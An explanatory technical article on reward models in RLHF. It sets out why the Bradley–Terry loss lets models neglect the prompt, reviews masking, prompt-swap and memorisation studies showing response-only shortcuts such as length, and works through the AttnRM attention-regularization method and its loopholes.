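# Context-dependence in reward models: training them to use the prompt

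## What is a reward model, and why can it learn to ignore the prompt?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a request and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Developers use the scores to train language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) and to choose among several outputs from the same model. Most reward models are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. RLHF uses human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

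The context, or prompt, is everything the reward model reads besides the response: the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and sometimes a profile of the user. The quality of a response depends on this context. For example, a three-line summary is a poor response to someone who asked for a full report, even if it would suit someone who asked for three lines. Yet a reward model can do well in training even when its scores hardly depend on the prompt. The training data and the loss function make this possible, as a little algebra can show.

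### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies collect them. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, a labeller chats with the model, gets two possible answers and marks the better one. Labellers often also record how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers mostly discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt and used every pair from each ranking, so nine answers gave 36 pairs. Pairs also come from users of chat products and from language models acting as judges. Lambert points out that the labels are only relative, so if both answers are wrong,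 "chosen" marks the less bad one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person compares them. Nobody asks that person how the two answers would compare under a different prompt, and this omission matters a good deal.

A reward model is usually built from a language model. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a linear projection from the final internal state to a single number, the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this conversion for models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The input is one sequence. In the layout given in *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025),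 the context comes first, then the response, then an end marker, and the score is computed from the model's state at that marker. The model also computes an output at every earlier position, but the standard recipe discards those outputs, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The architecture therefore gives the scoring position access to the whole prompt, but training determines how much the prompt affects the score.

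Developers then put the scores to work. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the "policy") writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the model it started as, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. Best-of-N selection is simpler and changes no weights: the language model writes N answers to one prompt, and the system returns whichever scores highest. Rejection sampling goes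 one step further and trains the language model on the winners.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard training loss comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

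The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. If a reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores were equal, the model would give each answer an equal chance of being preferred, and the loss would be log 2, about 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, summarizes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

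The slope of this curve determines how strongly training pushes to widen a gap. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.82 for the pair with its scores in the wrong order, 0.18 at a gap of 1.5, and only 0.02 at a gap of 4. A pair with a wide gap therefore has almost no further effect on training, whatever produced the gap. If the model widens the gap early by relying on a crude cue, this can leave too little training signal for it to learn something subtler.

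### Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel

Take any function g of the prompt alone and add it to every score, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + g(x). The new reward gap is

[r(x, chosen) + g(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + g(x)] = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

and g(x) has dropped out. Zhao proves this as a proposition: the two reward functions give exactly the same preference probabilities, so no quantity of comparisons within prompts can tell them apart.

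For most purposes this does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, g(x), also lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. That policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding g(x) to the reward multiplies this product by the same factor for every answer to x, and normalizing the probabilities cancels the factor. Best-of-N selection compares answers to one prompt, so g(x) doesn't affect its choice either.

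Comparing a reward model's scores across prompts causes problems. Lambert gives an example of rejection sampling with five prompts and four answers each, where the developer can keep either the best answer to each prompt or the five highest-scoring answers overall. The fifth prompt's answers score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and none of them makes the overall top five. Adding 0.6 to all four scores would not change the training loss or the best answer to each prompt. But the overall top five would then contain all four answers to the fifth prompt and only one from the other four prompts combined.

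Because any amount the prompt adds equally to both answers' scores cancels in the loss, a network could shift the score of every answer to a hard, rude or medical question by several points, and training would neither encourage nor correct this. The prompt affects the loss only when it changes the difference between the two scores. A prompt swap, which means scoring the same responses under a different prompt, should therefore be judged by whether this reward gap changes, since it proves little if both scores move together.

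### Why the responses alone can be enough

Without g(x), a reward has two parts: one that depends on the response alone, and one that depends on the prompt and response together. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, call them the prompt-free reward and the prompt-related reward. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on how much their sum favours the chosen response over the rejected one, regardless of which part creates the difference.

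The prompt-free part of the reward can nearly always fit the training data by itself. Mao and colleagues observe that the space of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset, so different training examples typically contain different response pairs. If no response occurs twice, a table could ignore the prompts and assign +3 to every chosen response in the training set and −3 to every rejected one. Every reward gap would then be 6, and the loss on every pair would be about 0.0025. The same approach works for rankings of nine answers, because the pairs within a ranking don't contradict each other and the table can assign nine descending scores.

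The table is an existence proof, but a poor description of what networks learn. Lambert notes that developers usually train a reward model for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which leaves little room for memorising. In one pass, a network can still learn regularities that hold across many pairs, and many of these are found in the responses. Length is the best known. Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the longer response won 80 percent of the time. A rule that looks only at length and gives the longer response a lead of log 4, about 1.39, reduces the average loss on such data from 0.69 to 0.50. When they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on this set in the ordinary way, the prompt-free gap rose quickly on pairs where the longer response won and fell on pairs where the shorter one won, as expected of a model that has learned this rule.

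Such a rule is a response-only shortcut, a way of predicting preferences from the responses alone. Researchers treat shortcuts as a general fault of reward models trained on pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) and *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) both propose training methods to counter them. Some of the prompt-free part is legitimate, since fluent grammar and correct arithmetic are visible in the response and are good under almost any prompt. A response also often reveals its prompt. For example, an answer that opens by explaining how sunlight scatters in air makes the question easy to guess.

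The prompt also contributes little because the same language model wrote both responses to it, so both are usually on topic. The training data therefore rarely include pairs in which only one response addresses the question. As a result, the reward model gets little practice at judging whether a response addresses the question at all, which is the most basic way a prompt matters.

Lambert describes a kind of preference data in which the better response depends on the prompt. A developer asks a language model for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without that condition. The poem that meets the condition becomes the chosen response, the other becomes the rejected one, and the prompt in the dataset includes the condition. But if this pair occurs only with this prompt, a reward model can fit the label without using the prompt, because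 "poems full of g's are better" fits it just as well as "poems should do what the user asked".

A response-only rule is unable to fit the labels only in a preference reversal, where the same two responses occur under two prompts with opposite labels. If the rule's scores for the two responses differ by d, its loss is −log σ(d) on one label and −log σ(−d) on the other. The average loss is smallest at d = 0, where it equals log 2, the same as assigning each response a probability of one half. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built datasets of such reversals, but ordinary preference data contain few of them.

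A reward model that ignores the prompt can still be fairly accurate on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data, because those pairs share the same regularities. The problem appears when the reward is used to train a policy. If the reward is some function s(y) of the response alone, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(s(y)/β), and this factor is the same for every prompt. The starting model still keeps the answers on topic, but a reward that favors length will lengthen both essays and one-line replies, even when the user asked for one line. Mao and colleagues and Dou and colleagues both report that reward models trained by the standard method neglect the prompt.

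### How much a preference depends on the prompt

Ignoring the prompt is a fault only when the prompt affects which response is better. Suppose one explanation of why the sky is blue describes sunlight bouncing off tiny bits of air, and another derives the scattering of light from its wavelength. The first is better for a child and the second for a physicist. But a fluent paragraph is better than a string of gibberish under almost any prompt, with rare exceptions such as a designer's request for random characters to test a font.

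Pitis and colleagues connect this contrast to a distinction by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They suspect that many or even most of the comparisons labellers make are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and the better etiquette advice may depend on where the reader lives.

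Information theory turns the distinction into a quantity. Let L be the label (which response wins), X the prompt, and Y₁ and Y₂ the two responses. The context dependence of a preference is the conditional mutual information

I(L; X | Y₁, Y₂) = H(L | Y₁, Y₂) − H(L | X, Y₁, Y₂)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a sure thing. In words: someone has both responses on the table and must guess which one the labeller preferred. Context dependence is how much of that person's uncertainty disappears, on average, on reading the prompt.

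| Response pair | Uncertainty without the prompt | Uncertainty with the prompt | Context dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky, child or physicist equally likely, labellers always agree | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, but one label in ten goes the wrong way | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Fluent text and gibberish, where one prompt in a thousand calls for gibberish | 0.01 bits | 0 bits | 0.01 bits |

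The definition averages over response pairs, which can hide large differences between them. *Contextual Control without Memory Growth in a Context-Switching Task* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to artificial agents in a navigation task where the context determines the goal. It finds clear dependence on context overall, but only some positions are near a point where the goal makes a difference. At many others, the agent would move the same way whatever the goal. For preferences too, the value for a particular pair, as in the table, is often more useful than the average.

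Measured context dependence also depends on which prompts count as possible for a given pair. The navigation study assumes that all contexts are equally likely, but preference data don't support that assumption. If each response pair occurs with exactly one prompt, the pair already determines the prompt within the dataset, so reading the prompt removes no uncertainty and the measured context dependence is zero, even for the blue-sky pair. As with the response-only table, the training set doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish a preference that depends on the prompt from one that doesn't. Someone has to supply other prompts for the same pairs, along with labels or at least informed guesses.

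A reward model cannot use information that is missing from the prompt. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65 percent between human annotators on binary comparisons, and they attribute part of the disagreement to unstated context, such as who is asking and why. If two annotators picture different readers, their disagreement looks like noise. Adding the reader's profile to the prompt turns some of that noise into context dependence.

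The same formula applies to a reward model if L is the label the model would predict. If the value is too low compared with the value for people, the model is neglecting the prompt. If it is too high, the model's choice is being affected by irrelevant context, which is text that should not change which response is better. Equal values would not prove that the model uses the prompt correctly, because mutual information measures how much the label depends on the prompt, not whether the prompt changes the label in the right direction. A reward model that always picked the derivation for the child and the simple story for the physicist would score 1 bit, the maximum.

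### Where to apply pressure

Anything in training that is meant to make a reward model use the prompt more is context pressure. It may be an extra term in the loss, a different weighting of the examples, or additional data. In the case of an extra term, the whole loss has the form

Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum over examples i of wᵢ × Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is a penalty for making too little use of the prompt on example i, wᵢ is the weight of that example, and λ sets the overall strength. Under uniform pressure every example has the same weight. Under selective pressure wᵢ is zero unless somebody, or some procedure, judges that the preference in example i depends on the prompt.

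Uniform pressure is easy to apply because nobody has to make that judgment. But it can distort rewards for pairs such as fluent text and gibberish. The correct reward gap for such a pair is wide and nearly constant across prompts, so a term that pushes for more prompt influence can increase it only by adding variation that no human preference supports. How much harm this does in practice has to be measured, and probably depends on λ and on how many such pairs the data contain.

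Selective pressure avoids that drawback but requires an estimate of context dependence, which ordinary preference data can't provide because each pair comes with only one prompt. One could ask people or a strong language model whether another plausible prompt would change which response wins. One could also measure how much the difference between the two responses' scores changes when the prompt is swapped, using the reward model being trained. This is convenient but rather circular, because a model that ignores the prompt will show no change even when the correct preference depends on it.

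A separate choice, easy to confuse with this one, is which *parts of the prompt* the pressure favours. A conversation of two thousand words may contain a single sentence that decides between the responses. The training method of Dou and colleagues, AttnRM, has a language model pick out the segments of the context that bear on the quality of the response, and rewards the reward model for attending to them. That sounds selective, and within each prompt it is. But the term applies to every training pair, so over examples the pressure is uniform. Mao and colleagues do roughly the reverse. Their method favours training examples on which the prompt-free gap is small and treats each prompt as a whole. (Their criterion describes the current state of the reward model and says nothing directly about whether people's preferences would change with the prompt, so it is at best a stand-in for context dependence.)

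Both of these choices have to be right. If a prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue for a six-year-old, and the two responses are a fluent answer and a string of gibberish, the child's age has no bearing on which response wins. A perfect relevance filter will still pick out the words "six-year-old", and uniform pressure will push the model to attend to them.

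## How much do trained reward models ignore the prompt?

The most direct way to measure how much a trained reward model uses the prompt is to delete part of the prompt and count how many verdicts become wrong. Dou and colleagues did this with a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. They trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 161,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. They then deleted increasing amounts of context from held-out conversations, starting from the beginning, and left the responses intact.

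| Context removed | Accuracy | Lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 22.0 points |
| 50% | 71.9% | 21.9 points |
| 90% | 68.5% | 18.5 points |
| 97% | 61.8% | 11.8 points |

With 90 percent of the context removed, a reward model kept 84 percent of its advantage over random guessing. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and often judged mainly from the response.

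This result comes partly from their choice to delete text from the start of the context. A conversation ends with the user's latest message, so the last tenth of a 1,000-word conversation is 100 words and may well contain the whole of the current request. They also split longer contexts into ten equal segments and had the language model GPT-4o mark which segments mattered for judging the responses. Relevant text appeared throughout but clustered near the end. Deleting from the start therefore removes the least useful text first, so the test probably overstates how much reward models ignore the prompt.

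The table also contains evidence that the model does use the prompt. Removing the first 90 percent of the context cost 3.5 points, and removing the next 7 percent cost another 6.6. A model that ignored the context entirely would have lost nothing at either step. (Some of the later loss may have a duller cause, since a context that begins in mid-sentence looks unlike anything in the training data.)

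### Responses that reveal their prompts

Accuracy can also survive the loss of the prompt because some pairs of responses can be judged without it. If one response gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney, anyone can guess the question and pick the right answer. But if one response is a three-line summary and the other a full report on the same subject, nobody can tell without the prompt which one the user asked for. A dataset contains an unknown mixture of both kinds of pair.

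The model's drop of 3.5 points is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the prompt can be inferred from the responses, even an ideal judge of whether the answer fits the question loses nothing when the prompt is hidden. If people who saw only the last tenth of each conversation also agreed with the labels 3.5 points less often, the model would be losing as much as it should. If their agreement fell by 15 points, the model would be ignoring a good deal of the prompt. Dou and colleagues compare the masked model only with the same model unmasked, which leaves both possibilities open.

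The same objection applies to a reward model that a developer trains and tests on responses alone. High accuracy would show that the labels in that dataset are predictable without prompts, but not how the model predicts them. The model might have learned to prefer longer answers, or it might infer the question from the answer and then check whether the answer fits. High accuracy also wouldn't show how a second model, trained with the prompts, uses them, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

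Researchers in natural language inference found this problem around 2018. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Several groups trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone, and these "hypothesis-only baselines" did far better than chance on widely used datasets. One reason was that the people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain labels, such as "nobody" for contradictions.

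The precedent is a good one, but it supported a stronger conclusion in language inference. The hypothesis "a man is sleeping" doesn't reveal whether the premise describes a man asleep or a man running, so a classifier that beats chance without the premise is almost certainly using such traces. An answer about Canberra, however, does reveal its question. Even in language inference, the baseline showed a weakness in the data but did not show how much any particular model trained on both sentences relied on it.

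### What attention weights can show

Dou and colleagues also examined their model's attention weights. A language model builds its state at each position partly by mixing information from earlier positions, and the attention weights are the proportions of that mix. At the position where the reward model computes its score, most of the weight went to special markers. Averaged over the layers in their plot, about 41 percent went to the marker that opens the input, 34 percent to the marker between context and response, 15 percent to the context and 10 percent to the response.

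They describe the context's share as small compared with the response's. That is true of each fifth of the context taken separately, which is how they plotted it, but the context as a whole received slightly more than the response. (It is usually longer, so its share per word may still be lower.)

A low attention weight on the context would not prove that the model ignores it. The marker between context and response comes after the context, so its state can summarize what the user said, and the scoring position can get that summary from the marker. The response tokens can carry information about the context in the same way. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models on long documents, compared attention weights with a measure that also accounts for how strongly the output reacts to each weight. Some tokens had a large influence on the output while receiving little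 attention. The paper treats this mismatch as a fault in the model, but it is also a reason not to infer neglect from attention weights.

Dou and colleagues then compared the model's attention on correct and incorrect verdicts, using RMB, a benchmark unlike the model's training data. They report that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly. But the attention weights in their plots add up to about 1 within the context in both cases, so the plots show only how attention was spread over the context, not how much the context received in total. The first fifth of the context received about 26 percent of this attention on correct verdicts and 17 percent on incorrect ones, while the last tenth received 16 percent on correct verdicts and 20 percent on incorrect ones.

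This is a correlation. The pairs the model got wrong may have been harder or come from conversations with a different structure, and either difference could affect both attention and accuracy. Testing whether attention to early turns improves verdicts requires changing the attention, which the paper's training method, AttnRM, tries to do.

### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues replaced the prompt instead of deleting it. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, to score preference pairs from two of its training datasets. They computed the reward gap for each pair under its own prompt, then again under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred on their original values. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mostly on the responses.

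Whether that is a fault depends on what the gap between the scores should be when both responses are off topic. For example, a reward model might score two explanations of why the sky is blue, one accurate and one muddled, as answers to a request for a pancake recipe. The gap should arguably be zero, since neither response helps anybody make pancakes, or arguably the same as for the original question, since the accurate explanation is still the better piece of writing. Labellers hardly ever see such pairs, so the training data don't show which is right.

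There is also a problem of arithmetic. Suppose a reward model gives each response a quality score q(y) and subtracts 5 points from any response that doesn't address the prompt. Under the original prompt both responses are on topic, and the gap is q(A) − q(B). Under a random prompt both are off topic, and the gap is

[q(A) − 5] − [q(B) − 5] = q(A) − q(B)

Suppose a reward model heavily penalizes responses that are irrelevant to the prompt. In the random-prompt test, both responses are off topic, so the penalties cancel and the model is indistinguishable from one that ignores the prompt. Telling them apart would require a pair in which only one response is off topic.

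The result of Mao and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the model's preferences depend mostly on details of the request, because random prompts would then scatter the gaps or pull them towards zero. But it can't distinguish a model that rightly prefers accurate text from one that wrongly prefers long text.

A swap is more informative if both responses stay on topic and the correct preference is known to change. Dou and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix. They used their HH-RLHF reward model to score the preference reversals of Pitis and colleagues, in which changing a written scenario changes which response is better. The model changed its preference correctly in 19 percent of cases and kept its old preference in the other 81 percent. A model that ignored the scenario would have kept its preference in every case, and one that chose at random under each scenario would have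 kept it in about half.

This result is the hardest to explain away of all those on this model. The responses are the same under both scenarios, so neither the position of the relevant text nor prompts that can be guessed from the responses can account for it. The main reservation is that the model was trained on ordinary conversations from HH-RLHF, while the reversals come with written scenarios, which were unfamiliar to it. It might do better on the kind of context it was trained on.

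The same appendix has two edited conversations that are instructive mainly for their limits. In the first, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a response about meal preparation scores 3.06. After the researchers rewrote the conversation so that the user wanted tips on reducing environmental impact, the same response scored 2.91. In the second, a user who needs a laptop for work and web browsing asks for models suited to office work, and a response listing three gaming laptops scores 1.52. When the researchers changed the final request to "a few more laptops", the score rose to 2.36, although the user had still said earlier that the laptop was for work.

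These are scores of single responses, and training doesn't make them comparable across prompts. The new prompt might have raised every answer's score by 0.84, whichever laptops the answer listed, so the scores don't show that the model uses only the last message.

### What the models learn instead

If reward models get much of their accuracy from the responses, we should be able to identify which features of the responses they use. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) investigates this by examining what a model gains from seeing a particular pair in training. It uses two human preference datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users and 21 language models. The subset of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs from 770 users, and a single language model wrote all the responses.

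On each collection they trained a reward model with one billion parameters 25 times, each time leaving out a different set of users, so that every pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of 5. For each pair they then computed

memorization = (average probability given to the human label when the pair was in training) − (the same average when it was held out)

A pair with a value of 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.40 when it is held out would score 0.55, the difference between the two, so the model gets the pair right only because it trained on it.

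Next they described each pair by how its two responses differed on 84 features, including length, complexity, emotion, politeness and compliance with the request. They added information about the users and the source of each response, and trained a small network to predict the reward model's behaviour. The network accounted for 52 percent of the variation in held-out performance on PRISM and 38 percent on Community Alignment. For pairs seen in training, it accounted for 56 percent and 63 percent.

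The details are consistent with the reward models using shortcuts that depend only on the response. On unseen pairs, they tended to prefer the longer, more complex and more compliant response. They had to memorize the exceptions, such as pairs where the user preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. On PRISM, they also learned the styles of the 21 language models and favoured some of them, and they did badly on unseen pairs where a user preferred a response from a language model that the reward models usually ranked low.

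Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorized most where users had a strong preference. They call this a waste of capacity, since an ideal model would memorize the cases where the preference was weak. The result is less surprising for PRISM, where the training loss included the strength of the user's preference, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the model had no direct access to that strength.

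The main experiments neither remove nor swap prompts, so they don't directly measure how much the models ignore the prompt. Some of the features also depend on the prompt, such as whether a response complies with the request, so the 52 percent can't be attributed to the responses alone. To study memorization, the researchers trained for three passes over the data, well past the best validation accuracy. An ordinary reward model trained for a single pass would probably memorize less. A smaller rerun with a three-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but that model is still small.

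On PRISM, responses that took sides on politically charged topics tended to get middling probabilities whether or not the model had trained on them. Which response is preferred in these pairs depends on the user's views, so the model may be missing context it needs rather than ignoring the prompt.

### User histories

Personalized reward models often receive a list of a user's earlier comparisons, each with its chosen and rejected response, before the new pair. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models learn the user's preferences from this list. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the history without changing the text of the responses, so that the history described a user with the opposite preferences. On average across three datasets of simulated users, 85.95 percent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same after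 the swap.

The models do use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48.44 to 97.06 percent. On test pairs, however, a model with the history reached only 53.33 percent, against 49.88 for one without it. The model probably used incidental cues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked before, as Wang and colleagues also suggest. Such cues can identify a training pair and so help the model recall its memorized label, but they are nearly useless for a new pair.

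Some responses are better for all users, so not every prediction should change when the labels are reversed. But on this dataset, a model without any history did no better than chance, so nearly every prediction should depend on the user. Wang and colleagues also built a method that writes the history into a small set of the model's weights instead of listing it in the prompt. With this method, 77.81 percent of predictions changed under reversal, and accuracy on the same test pairs rose to 75.40 percent. The histories evidently contained useful information that the ordinary models had not used. The study's two models are very small by current standards, at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow the labels better.

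These models used the context, but not the part that mattered, so "ignore" is not quite the right word. Deleting the history would have changed their behaviour a great deal, at least on the training pairs, and a masking test could therefore have missed the problem.

### Long documents and judges that explain themselves

Everything so far concerns reward models that output only a score. Developers also use language models as judges that read the prompt and both responses together, then write a verdict with an explanation. Mao and colleagues suggest that reading all three together may make a judge less likely to neglect the prompt, but they did not test this.

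The study by Tang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. Their benchmark, Long-RewardBench, has 1,900 examples with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, on tasks such as answering questions about a document, summarizing it and citing it. Many of the worse responses come from a language model that was given only part of the document, or the document with distracting text added. A judge often has to consult the document to spot what such a response lacks.

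In a first experiment with four judges, accuracy was high on contexts under 1,000 tokens, close to 100 percent for one judge on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50 percent. The results by length on a wider set of tasks are more mixed:

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |
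| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |

Ignoring the context can't explain the lowest figures, because a judge that ignored the document and guessed would be right about half the time. A score near zero means that the judge mostly failed to produce a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues did find that judges often broke the required output format when the input was long. They also found verdicts that ignored the document and explanations that contradicted the verdict, but the accuracy figures don't separate these failures.

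The rise at 128,000 tokens for the last two judges is also odd, and may come from the mix of tasks. For example, the benchmark has 107 safety examples at 4,000 tokens and none at 128,000. Still, the two judges' results show that some models can handle long contexts. All the judges in the table date from 2024 or 2025.

Reward models that output only a score did better overall. Two of them averaged 47.6 and 50.1 percent across the whole benchmark, which includes rankings of up to four responses. The best judge without special training reached 42.7 percent, and guessing would give 37.5. Models that output only a score can't make formatting errors, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Their higher scores don't show that they read the documents more carefully, since a summary by a model that saw only half the text may simply look less detailed.

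Tang and colleagues then trained judges to handle long contexts. They had a strong model judge responses using only the relevant passages, then added the rest of the document to make a long training example. A further round of training favoured explanations that agreed with the judge's verdicts. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller judge than most in the table, rose from 25.2 to 87.0 percent at 128,000 tokens. Some of that gain must come from better formatting, because the judge started well below chance.

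Judges that write out their reasoning can therefore have the same fault, though these numbers don't measure how large it is. An explanation that cites the document also doesn't prove that the verdict depended on the document, given how often explanations and verdicts disagreed. Testing that would require changing the document and checking whether the verdict changes.

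## How can training raise a reward model's attention to the prompt?

One way to make a reward model attend more to the prompt is to add a term to the training loss that rewards this attention. Dou and colleagues did this with AttnRM after their masking test convinced them that ordinary reward models judge mainly from the response. Later work has also copied attention patterns from a smaller model that processes both responses together, and given a reward model a separate mechanism for processing the system prompt. Each of these methods improved some results. It is harder to establish whether they did so by making the model's judgments depend more on the prompt, because a network can attend to a word without letting it affect the judgment.

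### How attention works

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama-3.1-8B model that Dou and colleagues used. In each layer, every position in the text computes three vectors from its current state: a query, a key and a value. A position compares its query q with the key kᵢ of each position i that it can see, which gives a score

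sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight and uses the sum, a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, to update the position's state. A token's key therefore affects how much weight the token receives, and its value determines what the token adds to the sum at a given weight. The layer does this several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own queries, keys and values.

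In a reward model, the position that matters most is the end marker, where the model computes the reward.

### The two terms in AttnRM

In every layer, AttnRM takes the score between the end marker's query and the key of each context token. The average over all context tokens and layers is the attention strength, Z, and training pushes it up. When Dou and colleagues used this term alone, the model tended to raise the average by giving very large scores to a few tokens, which might be useful only on the training set. They therefore added a penalty on the disparity, J, which is the standard deviation of the scores across the context tokens. For each preference pair, training minimizes

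Bradley–Terry loss − β × Z + γ × J

where Z and J are averages over the chosen and the rejected response, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. (The printed formula for J adds up the scores over the layers where it should presumably average them. Taken literally, it would outweigh the strength term at these settings and push the average score towards zero.)

In this example, the prompt is "Explain rainbows to children", with one layer and one token per word. The four words have scores of 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the markers and the response together contribute 100 to the softmax denominator. The bonus in the table is the amount that the two terms subtract from the loss, 0.5 × Z − 0.2 × J.

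| Change | Context scores | Z | J | Bonus | Context's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 12% |
| All four words up by 1 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 27% |
| Only "rainbows" up by 4 | 1, 6, 0, 1 | 2 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 80% |
| Every score in the input up by 1 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 12% |

Raising "rainbows" by 4 gives the same strength as raising all four words by 1, but it puts 79 percent of the attention on a word that has no information about the audience. The disparity term therefore gives it a smaller bonus, 0.53 compared with 0.86 for raising all four words.

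The last row shows a loophole in AttnRM's formulas. They use the scores before the softmax, although the paper's introduction describes these scores as softmax attention. If the scores of the context, the markers and the response all rise by the same amount, the softmax cancels the increase and the attention weights don't change. The model then gets the full bonus without attending more to the context. A network could come close to this by adding a common component to all its keys.

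Using raw scores also leaves the strength term unbounded. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss shrinks as the reward gap widens, but the gradient of the strength term is the same size at any score. When the model already judges a pair correctly by a wide margin, nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the attention terms. Many of these are probably pairs where the better response would win under almost any prompt.

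The attention terms also apply in the same way to the chosen and rejected responses. A token's key and value depend only on that token and those before it, so the context tokens have the same keys and values for both responses, and only the end marker's query differs. If extra attention to the context adds the same amount to both rewards, it cancels in the reward gap, like any other term that depends only on the prompt. AttnRM relies on the Bradley–Terry loss to turn the extra attention into better preference predictions.

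### Choosing which text to attend to

Much of a long conversation is irrelevant to the final answer, and raising attention to all of it could distract the reward model. Tang and colleagues found that in long contexts, the attention of existing reward models fails to connect the response with the critical segments. AttnRM therefore uses a language model, called the verifier, to mark the relevant segments before training starts.

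Dou and colleagues reuse the ten equal segments from their analysis of where relevant text appears. For each segment, the verifier receives the full context, both responses and the segment, then writes out its reasoning and answers yes or no. Z and J then cover only the tokens in segments that received a yes. In the rainbow example, suppose the verifier answers yes for "to children". Z starts at 0.5, the average of the two words' scores, 0 and 1. Raising both scores by 1 increases Z to 1.5 and the words' combined share of attention from 3 to 8 percent.

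The verifier selects text within an example and doesn't choose which examples receive attention pressure. But if it outputs "no" for all ten segments, Z is an average over zero tokens, which is undefined, and the paper's appendix gives no rule for this case. If the program skips the attention terms for that pair, the verifier also serves as a crude way to select which pairs receive pressure. If the program uses the whole context instead, the pairs in which the verifier found no relevant text receive the broadest pressure.

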